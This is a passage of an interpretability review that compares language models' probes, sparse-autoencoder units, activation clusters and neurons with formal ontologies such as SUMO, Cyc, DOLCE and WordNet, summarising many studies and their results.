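Categories are useful partly because what is true of a category should be true of its members. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four models questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" The word "daxable" is made up, so the answer can't have been in a model's training data. Half the questions paired a category with a true member. The rest used non-members, half of them chosen for their similarity to the category, such as bee for bird or headlight for vehicle.

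The models answered in line with the taxonomy in 79–90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But they were also more inclined to say yes when the two things were alike, and their confidence correlated at 0.59–0.68 with a measure of similarity based on human judgements. Rodriguez and colleagues then searched for the part of the activations that controls these answers. They found that it combined category membership with similarity, and they could not separate the two.

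In SUMO, a rule about birds applies to penguins exactly as it does to robins. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people, by contrast, extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. The models resemble people more than they resemble an ontology in this respect. This supports the view that models and people share categories, since that view doesn't require categories to have sharp boundaries.

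Sakata and colleagues' steering results also support that view. Directions derived from human-built trees often changed answers as the trees predict, even on branches not used to fit the map. Steering worked worst for research topics, whose categories come from a bibliographic index and depend more on convention. But the imagined drawing network would pass a similar test even though it has no variable for "giraffe". Sakata and colleagues swapped whole categories, and changing a single attribute instead might show whether language models work like that network.

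Like the work on word vectors, these studies did not test a sensible alternative to the human-built hierarchy. A dolphin, for example, can be grouped with other sea creatures or with other performers in marine parks, as well as with other cetaceans. If directions for those groupings steered a model's answers as reliably as the direction for Cetacea does, the zoologists' category would be one of several that the model uses.

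## How far formal ontologies such as SUMO and Cyc have been tested

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of SUMO's or Cyc's axioms against the features of a language model. These axioms are logical rules that connect categories, whereas most of the trees that researchers have compared with language models record only which category sits above which. A model could have a direction for every SUMO category and still break many of the axioms. HatCat, a monitoring project, trains probes for SUMO and WordNet categories, but these probes don't test the axioms. The available evidence comes from other ontologies, and most of it concerns labels or simple is-a links.

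### What axioms add to labels

In a formal ontology, a category inherits every rule that applies to the categories above it. An early version of SUMO, shown in the University of Ottawa's *Organism comparison table*, has an axiom that every animal has a cell, so nobody has to enter separately that dogs have cells. The table also lists Plant as disjoint from Animal. Other axioms connect categories through relations such as part and whole. For example, every piece of tissue is part of some organism.

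Separate linear probes can't guarantee inheritance or disjointness. A probe for "animal" divides the activation space along a flat boundary and classifies activations on one side as animals. The dog side of a "dog" probe can lie wholly inside the animal side only if the two boundaries are parallel, which would make "dog" just a stricter threshold on the animal score. "Cat" would be another threshold on the same score, so either every dog would count as a cat or every cat as a dog. For two categories to be disjoint, their probes must point in exactly opposite directions, and a third category can't be opposite to both.

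A fair test has to check whether the ontology's rules hold for activations the model produces, and whether they still hold after an intervention. If a researcher defines the dog region as the animal region with further boundaries added, inheritance holds by definition and has not been tested.

### One SUMO axiom as a test

A 2001 version of SUMO hosted by the University of Ottawa contains an axiom that would suit such a test. In simplified notation:

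if Killing(k), agent(k, a) and patient(k, p), then Organism(a) and Organism(p)

The agent does the killing and the patient is the victim, and both must be organisms. In English, "kill" applies more broadly, since a frost can kill tomatoes and a committee can kill a proposal. The researcher would therefore need sentences about literal killing by living things, along with probes for Killing and Organism that work on words they weren't trained on.

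Researchers could then use invented words to test whether the model applies the rule to something new. If it does, the activation at "wug" should score higher on the organism probe after "A dax killed a wug" than after "A dax moved a wug", because one can also move a stone. This comparison is needed because if 90% of the things in the test sentences are organisms anyway, a model that ignores the rule will seem to obey it 90% of the time. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at "dax" can't reflect the verb that follows it, so researchers would have to check "dax" at a later mention.

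To test whether the model uses its direction for Killing, the researcher could replace it with one for Moving. The model should then be less likely to continue the text as if the wug had been alive. The rule also works in reverse, so if the text has already described a wug as a kind of stone, the model should stop treating the sentence as literal killing. Word association could easily produce the forward inference, since "killed" often appears near words for living things, but it is less likely to produce the reverse one.

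Under another SUMO axiom, an organism acting as the agent of a process is alive while the process lasts. Together, the two axioms imply that the dax was alive when it killed the wug, which neither implies alone. A model that passed all these checks would match this small part of SUMO in more than its labels. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned the broader English sense of "kill".

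### Probes for DOLCE categories

The closest published test of a formal upper-level ontology used DOLCE, which was designed to capture the categories behind human language and reasoning. In *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022) used an existing mapping from WordNet to DOLCE to label words in a large collection of English texts. After checking the labels by hand, they had 2,760 examples, divided equally among six classes. They classed "ventricle" as a biological object and "car" as a functional object without agency. They classed "appendix" as an information object in a sentence about a document, though the word can also mean a body part.

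They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that learn by filling in missing words. For each model, they trained linear probes and small neural networks at 50 levels of complexity and reported the level with the highest selectivity over random labels. The table shows results for probes that read the activations of the word itself. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.17.

| Model | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Nonlinear: accuracy | Nonlinear: selectivity |
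|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| BERT large | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

Probes can decode the classes, but far from perfectly. The results are mixed on whether nonlinear probes do better, although Jullien and colleagues conclude that they are much better on every task. BERT base's linear probe was less accurate than its nonlinear one but more selective. BERT large's nonlinear probe must have scored about 0.45 on random labels, so much of its accuracy may have come from memorising words. The gap was clearer when the probes were given an average over the word and its whole sentence. For RoBERTa large, the nonlinear probe's accuracy was then 0.57 and the linear probe's was 0.40. A class as broad as "information object" may consist of several clusters that no single flat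 boundary separates from everything else.

Jullien and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa themselves on the labels, which raised accuracy to 86–90%. This training changed the models, however, and used 60% of the examples, compared with 20% for the probes. The result shows that the models can easily learn DOLCE's classes, but it doesn't show whether they had them before this training.

None of this tests DOLCE's axioms. The probes had to pick exactly one of the six classes for each word, which presupposes that the classes exclude one another. In another version, the probes predicted whether a given class was right for a word, but each word still had only one correct class. Their accuracy across the four models was 0.56–0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Only one of the six classes covers events, although the distinction between objects and events is among the most basic in DOLCE.

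### Subsumption in OWL ontologies

OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is a standard for publishing formal ontologies on the web. In an OWL ontology, category D subsumes category C if every instance of C must be an instance of D. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, tested whether RoBERTa could recognise such pairs. They turned each pair into a sentence of the form "It is a C? ___, it is a D" and compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave to words such as "Yes" and "No" in the blank.

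Finding wrong pairs took care because a fact missing from an OWL ontology may still be true. For example, an ontology that records only that paella contains chicken leaves open whether paella can also contain chorizo. He et al. treated two categories as disjoint if doing so caused no contradiction and no named category fell under both. Some of the wrong pairs were random, and others were categories with the same parent.

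The tests used Schema.org, a general vocabulary for web data, and ontologies of diseases, food and genes. For food and genes, they also included complex categories built from several conditions. For example, a sunflower seed is a seed that derives from the plant *Helianthus annuus*, and a wrong version replaces "seed" with "fruit". The table gives percentage accuracy for the large version of RoBERTa in the first four rows and for a simple classifier using word2vec vectors in the last.

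| Training examples per answer | Schema.org | Diseases | Food | Genes | Food, complex | Genes, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 60.1 | 54.6 | 56.1 | 50.4 |
| 4 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 64.1 | 56.9 |
| 32 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 80.8 | 81.6 |
| 128 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| 128, word2vec | 73.0 | 70.8 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 63.8 | 66.4 |

Without examples, RoBERTa did little better than a coin toss. Fine-tuning it on 64 examples helped a great deal. That is too few to teach a classification of more than 11,000 diseases, so RoBERTa must already have had much of the relevant information or found a shortcut.

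One possible shortcut is that the second category in a correct pair tends to be more general. The wrong pairs don't rule this out, because they can't include a correct pair in reverse. For example, "Is an animal a dog?" can't appear because the selection rule excludes pairs with a shared subcategory, and "dog" counts as a subcategory of both "animal" and "dog". High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model knows the direction of the is-a relation, which averaged concept vectors also failed to capture.

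*Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?* (2024) instead supplies the ontology in the prompt. The models it tests are mostly good at working out which categories fall under which when the ontology is small, but they have more trouble classifying individuals when given a large collection of facts about individuals. These results are evidence of reasoning from stated axioms. Like the RoBERTa results, they concern a model's answers and don't show which features produced them.

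### Sparse autoencoders and ontology matching

Two studies connect formal ontologies to learned features through ontology matching, the task of finding which categories in different ontologies mean the same thing. *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde, 2025) starts with 16 OWL ontologies about academic conferences, which contain 867 class definitions. A reference list gives 174 matching pairs.

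They wrote out each class as text, including its parent classes and relations, and machine-translated it into French and Chinese. They ran each version through Gemma 2 2B and used an SAE with about 16,000 units to decompose the activations at every layer. For each class, they kept only the units that fired on both the English text and a translation, and averaged their strengths. They expected this to remove units that respond to the grammar or vocabulary of one language.

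O'Reilly and colleagues then measured how well the similarity between two classes' units predicted whether the reference list paired them. With short descriptions, the correlation rose from 0.09 for English alone to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. With longer descriptions, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese. Units shared across languages therefore seem to carry some of the meaning, but a second English wording might also have filtered out noise, and the study didn't test that. The units left for the class Author had automatic labels about the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". None of these resembles the concept of an author, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels don't make intuitive sense.

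Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, obtained stronger results from a larger range of systems, including ontologies, databases, computer programs and formal mathematics. Their method gives more weight to rare SAE units. If unit i fires on nᵢ of N symbols, they multiply its average strength by

log(N / (1 + nᵢ))

or by zero if this is negative. A unit that fires on every symbol therefore counts for nothing. The method then ranks possible counterparts by the cosine between their weighted lists of units, and it needs no examples of correct matches.

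The table shows each method's average score on four of the tasks, using Gemma 2 9B. A method scores 1 when it ranks the right counterpart first, 1/2 when it ranks it second, and so on.

| Task | Text matching | Ordinary activations | SAE units, unweighted | SAE units, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference ontologies, Chinese to English | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| Two ontologies that cover diseases | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.696 | 0.817 |
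| Mouse anatomy to human anatomy | 0.734 | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.886 |
| Two general knowledge bases | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.962 |

Most of the improvement comes from the weighting. Without it, a unit labelled "mathematical or programming notation", which fires on 99% of ordinary text, was among the five largest contributors to nearly every match. With weighting, a unit labelled "fees and payment structures" contributed 88% of the match between a Chinese word for fee and "fee for conference", and the correct answer moved from 40th place to first.

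The method also depends on its learned units. When Yang and colleagues replaced them with random directions but kept the weighting, it did worse than ordinary activations on every task. But simpler corrections to the activations sometimes worked about as well as the full method. On the Chinese task, removing the direction along which activations vary most between symbols gave a score of 0.760, slightly above the weighted SAE's. The biomedical tasks were easier than they may sound, because about half of their correct pairs have identical names.

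These results show that features learned without labels can help translate between human ontologies, but not that the features match either ontology. Map coordinates can likewise help match districts on two maps without containing any district boundaries. Most of the matches between ontology terms relied on one or two rare units, which suggests that some units are close to familiar concepts. But the method doesn't test is-a links, because those have a direction and the similarity it scores is symmetric. It also uses an ontology's axioms only as context for the model.

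### Building an ontology into a model

A researcher can also train a match into the system. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on made-up biographies of 1,000 people. They then built an SAE with 100,000 free units and six reserved ones, one each for birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Training had the usual goals of accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but it also rewarded the SAE for activating the right reserved unit for each question. It discouraged the free units from carrying the same information and required the answer to be predictable from the reserved units alone.

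In a middle layer, the right reserved unit was the strongest for 91% of questions with unfamiliar wording. The units could also control the output. Adding another relation's direction at a strength of 2 made GPT-2 give that relation's correct answer 85% of the time. For instance, asked where one person went to college, it replied "Dance", the major listed in that person's biography. At a strength of 10, the success rate fell to 23%.

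In an ordinary SAE, each of these relations was spread over hundreds or thousands of units. This is weaker evidence against a match in untrained features than it seems, because the measure counts every unit by its average strength, including units that fire on all questions. The rarity weighting used in ontology matching shows how much such units can hide. The reserved units pass tests for decodability and use, but only because training assigned them to those relations, and their "ontology" is a list of six relations with no axioms.

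Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, inserted chosen concepts into the model itself. They used a small sentence model whose activations have 384 numbers, and selected 100 concepts from Wikipedia's category graph by searching for those that best distinguished a set of texts. Each concept has a vector, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix M. The new layer replaces the activation h with

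M⁺Mh

where Mh scores h on each concept and M⁺, a kind of inverse of M, turns the scores back into an activation. They then retrained the later layers to work with the result. In a version with general-purpose concepts, accuracy on news topics went from 91.6% to 91.8%, and accuracy on the sentiment of reviews went from 90.8% to 90.4%.

These figures don't show that the original model used Wikipedia's categories. The layer preserves whatever lies in the space spanned by the 100 vectors, so any other 100 vectors spanning the same space would pass on the same activation. The named concepts are convenient coordinates for inspecting or adjusting the model, but the accuracy doesn't depend on the names. Sorting news into a few topics also needs far fewer than 100 directions.

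### What Cyc holds that models may lack

The fullest comparison of Cyc with language models, Lenat and Marcus's *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, makes an argument but reports no experiment. They point out that people rarely write down what everyone knows. For example, hardly anyone has written that people believe cats can breathe. The Cyc team looked for such knowledge by asking what the writer of an ordinary sentence assumes readers know. In a sentence about someone leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. If "head" were replaced with "roof", "its" would refer to the barn.

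Cyc can also combine its axioms into an argument that a person can inspect. For example, if a parent sees their daughter take her first step, Cyc can use rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile" to infer that the parent is probably smiling. Cyc ties each statement to a context, so it can represent Jedi as existing in *Star Wars* but not in the real world. Lenat and Marcus argue that language models lack this kind of explicit knowledge and can't reliably trace an answer to its sources.

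The point about unwritten knowledge is weaker than it seems, because text gives models some of the same evidence that the Cyc team used. The horse sentence leaves out the fact that barns lack heads, but a model that represents this fact will better predict how such a text continues. Lenat and Marcus also cite errors by ChatGPT, which once replied that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. Those examples date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. Yang, Meng and colleagues mention that AI now contributes formal proofs on open mathematical problems. A more lasting difference is that researchers can look up the axioms behind Cyc's answer but have to infer a model's rules from experiments.

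Cyc does most of its reasoning outside its logical language, CycL, using more than 1,100 specialised programs that store the same knowledge in other forms. For example, one program answers whether Austin is in the Milky Way by looking up a precomputed result instead of following a chain of locations. The team switched off Cyc's general theorem prover about a decade before the article, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

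A language model that stores many conclusions separately, or uses different mechanisms for places and animals, doesn't necessarily conflict with Cyc. Requiring the model to contain a copy of each axiom would set a standard that Cyc's own fast reasoning programs don't meet. It would be fairer to test whether the model's features lead to the conclusions that the axioms imply, including for invented words and after interventions.

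## Whether units found without labels match human categories

Most of the tests described so far began with a category from an ontology and looked for it in a model. Researchers can also begin with the model, group its activations automatically, and then check whether people have names for the groups.

### Clusters of word activations

Two studies clustered language models' activations without using labels. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) ran 250,000 news sentences through BERT and kept the activations of about 210,000 word occurrences at each layer. Their algorithm started with each occurrence in its own cluster, then repeatedly merged the two clusters whose union added least to the spread within clusters, until 1,000 were left. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) used the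 same procedure on seven models, with 25,000 different words in up to ten contexts each.

Both teams then labelled the words automatically under several existing schemes. A cluster counted as matched if at least 90% of its words had the same label.

| Type of label | BERT's last layer (Dalvi and colleagues) | Seven models, average over layers (Sajjad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 30% | 13–26% |
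| Capitalisation | 23% | 7–11% |
| Semantic tag, such as person or unit of measurement | 10% | 7–16% |
| Grammatical role (CCG tag) | 8.7% | up to 14% |
| Phrase type | 6.3% | up to 7% |
| WordNet | 3.9% | 11–21% |
| First word of a sentence | 3.5% | under 1% |
| Shared string of letters | 2.0% | up to 48% |
| Psychologists' word lists (LIWC) | 1.5% | 5–16% |
| Suffix | 0.5% | 1–25% |

WordNet does much better in the right-hand column, probably because it includes the early layers. In both studies, WordNet matches were most common near the input and declined towards the output, while matches with parts of speech peaked later. Sajjad and colleagues point out that WordNet labels don't depend on context, and neither do the activations at the very bottom of a model. Higher layers can represent the leaf of a plant and the leaf of a table differently, but a label looked up by word is the same for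 both. The decline therefore doesn't show that later layers stop grouping words by meaning.

The WordNet labels were also very broad. Sajjad and colleagues used WordNet's top-level groupings, including 26 for nouns, such as food, plant and artifact. A match with one of these gives no information about narrower categories like mammal or carnivore, which make up most of the hierarchy.

The models differed considerably in how many clusters matched any label. Sajjad and colleagues also merged the part-of-speech and semantic tags into coarser ones, for example by treating all verb forms as verbs.

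| Model | Any label | Any label, coarser tags | Part of speech | Part of speech, coarser tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% | 55.3% | 17% | 39% |
| BERT, cased | 47.2% | 61.5% | 13% | 42% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% | 62.9% | 18% | 43% |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4% | 63.6% | 16% | 43% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% | 64.0% | 17% | 42% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% | 77.7% | 26% | 53% |
| XLM-R | 72.4% | 81.0% | 24% | 47% |

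XLM-R and multilingual BERT cover many languages and break words into short pieces, so many of their clusters are groups of words that share letters. XLM-R's score of 72.4% therefore doesn't mean that it organises meaning more like people do. Several of the English-only models matched WordNet better.

The 90% rule is also lenient, because a cluster can match a label while covering only a small part of it. In BERT's last layer, 297 clusters matched one of at most 48 part-of-speech tags, which is at least six clusters per tag on average. Two of these clusters contain decimal numbers. Dalvi and colleagues found that one holds percentages, as in "2.4 percent", and the other holds sums of money, as in "2.4 million dollars". Both count as matches for "cardinal number", although each covers only part of that category and the label doesn't distinguish percentages from sums of money.

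Sajjad and colleagues also had to choose the number of clusters. They tried two standard methods for finding the best number. With one, the fit kept improving without levelling off as they added clusters. The other, which gives higher scores to compact, well-separated clusters, scored highest with only ten. They chose 1,000 as a compromise between many tiny clusters and a few huge ones, and found similar trends across layers with 600. If the activations had one natural level of detail, we might expect at least one of these methods to have found it.

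### Clusters that matched no label

Between 28% and 56% of the clusters in Sajjad and colleagues' models matched nothing. Dalvi and colleagues sort such clusters into three kinds.

Some clusters mix known categories. One cluster in BERT contains several forms of verbs, so it matches neither "past tense" nor "present tense", though it is plainly a group of verbs. Another combines singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. Sajjad and colleagues found place names grouped with the adjectives derived from them. They tested how far mixtures could explain the clusters by matching each cluster to a combination of part-of-speech tags, and concluded that up to three tags were enough for most. Their figures show this for only the two multilingual models; in the other five, up to three tags covered 38–45% of clusters. Allowing more tags per cluster also makes a match easier, whether or not the combination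 means anything.

Other clusters, such as a group of compound words, make sense to people but match nothing on the lists. Dalvi and colleagues showed three annotators 279 clusters from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. The annotators judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They produced 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning. Many of these were much finer than the standard tags. For example, BERT had separate clusters for baseball players and soccer players, whose names a tagger would simply mark as "person".

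Annotators could not make sense of the remaining 36 clusters (13%). In the cased version of BERT, about 53% of clusters matched no label, averaged over layers. If the last layer is typical, at least three-quarters of the unmatched clusters were meaningful to people, so most of the mismatch comes from gaps in the lists of labels. This gives little support to the idea that models are full of concepts people can't grasp. However, annotators asked to find a theme in a list of words will sometimes find one by chance, and the study had no comparison with random lists.

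Some of the meaningful clusters group words differently from the usual ontologies. BERT separated animals into land, sea and flying groups, whereas WordNet's main chain for "dog" follows zoological descent. BERT also grouped words for female relatives, such as "Granny" and "Aunt", with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "nanny", which Dalvi and colleagues attribute to associations in the training text. An ontology builder would probably not propose that category, but a reader can easily see where it came from.

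Clustering puts each occurrence of a word in exactly one group, so it can't represent a word as both an animal and a plural. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can, because several units can fire on the same token.

### Larger autoencoders and finer units

The units an SAE learns depend on how many the researcher gives it. In 2023, Anthropic researchers found a unit that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, three units replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for text that had been encoded as base64. This is called feature splitting, and it also happened to a unit for mathematical text in general, which split into units for particular kinds of mathematics.

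Splitting could occur even if the categories were fixed and a larger SAE only described them in more detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether this is what happens in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They note that Anthropic had already found units in 2024 for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent.

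Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 units, then added single units from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Adding a unit should improve the reconstruction if it carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the information is then counted twice. They found units of both kinds. In the SAE with 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart (a cosine of at least 0.7 between output directions) in the 768-unit SAE.

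One of the new units fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar units in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When that unit fired, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than usual, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. So the smaller SAE had missed something in the activations, and a researcher who searched it for a matching unit would have wrongly concluded that GPT-2 had none. Likewise, failing to find a WordNet synset among an SAE's units may only mean that the SAE is too small.

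Some units in larger SAEs also combined units from smaller ones. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six units are enough to describe every coloured shape, but an SAE with nine units can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the combined units. Suppose the directions for blue and square are at right angles and the activation is their sum, with each part of length 1. Two separate units would each fire with strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing along the diagonal would fire with strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE can therefore learn "blue square" even if the network handles colour and shape separately. The same problem arises in the imagined drawing network, whose SAE acquires a giraffe unit.

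To see whether real units were combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the output directions of the first. It had 2,304 units and broke each of the original 49,152 directions into about four parts. They give these examples:

| Original unit | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | science; fame; outer space; Germany; electricity; an initial capital E |
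| Rugby | sport in general; leagues; Ireland; an initial R |
| Android operating system | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

A language model given only descriptions of a unit's parts picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts came from a second SAE and resembled the units in an ordinary SAE of about the same size. But they left about 45% of the variance in the original directions unexplained, and someone had to choose the second SAE's size, so we have no more reason to treat them as the basic units than the original units.

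An ontology may also include only some of a unit's parts. It would put Einstein under scientist and rugby under sport, and both of those categories appear among the parts. But the parts also include Germany, Ireland and the first letter of the word, which are associations or facts about spelling that an is-a hierarchy leaves out.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs of the same size on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They paired each unit in one SAE with a unit in another to maximize the average similarity, once using the vectors that detect the features and once using the output directions. They counted a pair as shared if both comparisons produced it and its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

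Two SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, had about 33,000 units each and shared 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units each, shared 30%. The share of unmatched units fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others.

The unshared units were harder to explain on average, but many were still understandable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. Its closest match in the second SAE (similarity 0.10) was described as firing on short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the first SAE would have no reason to suspect that finding this legal category depended on the starting numbers.

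Units overlapped more in SAEs that use a sparsity penalty than in those that keep only the k strongest units, and less in larger SAEs than in smaller ones. Earlier studies of smaller, penalty-based SAEs on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of units recurred. The difference between these results supports Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that an SAE is a useful way to divide the activations but not a list of the features a model actually uses.

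A larger study suggests that the disagreement is less serious than those percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each unit had a close counterpart in the others. The average was about 75%, but most units were either stable, recurring in nearly every run, or unstable, recurring in almost none. Removing stable units damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable units fire.

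Stable and unstable units also differed in meaning. Automatic explanations of unstable units mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable units. Explanations of stable units more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broad groupings of meaning. At least in this model, the units most like human categories tend to be the ones that recur. But a plausible explanation doesn't establish that a unit reflects something the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues point to earlier work in which SAEs trained on networks with random weights also received plausible explanations.

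Together, the unstable units covered much the same part of the activation space in every run but divided it differently, so they weren't just noise either. Similarly, one person can give positions on a flat map by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and north-west. Both can describe every point, and neither pair of directions is more correct. For these units, a pluralist can say that the SAE has found a real region of the model's activations without finding real divisions inside it.

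### A return to single neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed unsuitable as units. Each layer of a language model contains a block of hidden units called neurons. Each neuron computes one number, aᵢ, and the block adds to the activation the sum

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where wᵢ is a fixed vector belonging to neuron i. The sum has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact, and no researcher chose the number of terms. In 2023, Anthropic nevertheless concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study, because many respond to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

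Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that judgement in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. Cammarata audited neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and roughly estimated that 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had classed only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

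Newer models and better tools may explain much of the increase, but the figure also depends on how one counts. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and the researcher has to decide whether that is one function or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against relying on the exact number.

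In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give more systematic evidence from another Qwen model. For each input, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy, because a description that only gets the topic right will rule out most random text. In a stronger test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

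*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented things related to that fact. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons' output vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, which is evidence that the model uses what they represent.

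These findings weaken the original case for SAEs. So does an earlier finding by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE units (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). But a sparse description can still be long. inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9% (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has one clear function, no short list of categories describes what the model does with a single token. The post doesn't test the 90% estimate.

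### Whether neurons are a privileged unit

Neurons have a special status that SAE units lack. A model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so applying it to mixtures of neurons instead gives a different result. For example, if the function is max(0, x) and two neurons have values 1 and −1, the outputs are 1 and 0. The same pair can be described by its sum and difference, each divided by √2, which are 0 and √2. The function leaves these values unchanged, so converting back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The neurons, rather than the rotated coordinates, are therefore the right coordinates for this step of the computation. The unembedding vectors have no such special coordinates, since one can transform them and the final activation together without changing any output.

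So the strongest form of pluralism, in which every way of dividing up a model's computation is equally good, is wrong for neurons. But Cammarata's own experiments on image models show that a privileged unit doesn't bring a privileged set of categories. Cammarata trained versions of one network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron covers many kinds of car, and in large ones, separate neurons cover specific kinds. Neurons split as the network grows, much as SAE units split as the SAE grows. The level of detail within a given network is a fact about that network, but it changes with network size.

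All this is compatible with the view that people and models share categories. "Car" and a particular kind of car belong to the same ordinary classification at different levels, so the two networks may have the same hierarchy and differ only in how specific their units are. If so, the instability of units is mostly a difference in specificity. WordNet also contains both levels and doesn't specify which to use.

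Other units don't fit into a single tree of categories. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" in two settings, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the same in both, but a program and an evangelist have almost nothing in common in an ontology, and there would be no reason for SUMO to include a class that groups them. Cammarata describes another neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then during training came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. What it detects can be explained as a series of small extensions but not defined as a class.

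Broad ontology categories may also be too general for any single unit to represent. Dalvi and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components in BERT's activations that could identify a category. They needed 74 for "person" but only 19 for Muslim names, one of the narrow groups found by clustering. These components are not neurons of the kind Cammarata studied, and the comparison covers only two categories. But it suggests that a model may represent something like "person" through many narrower features.

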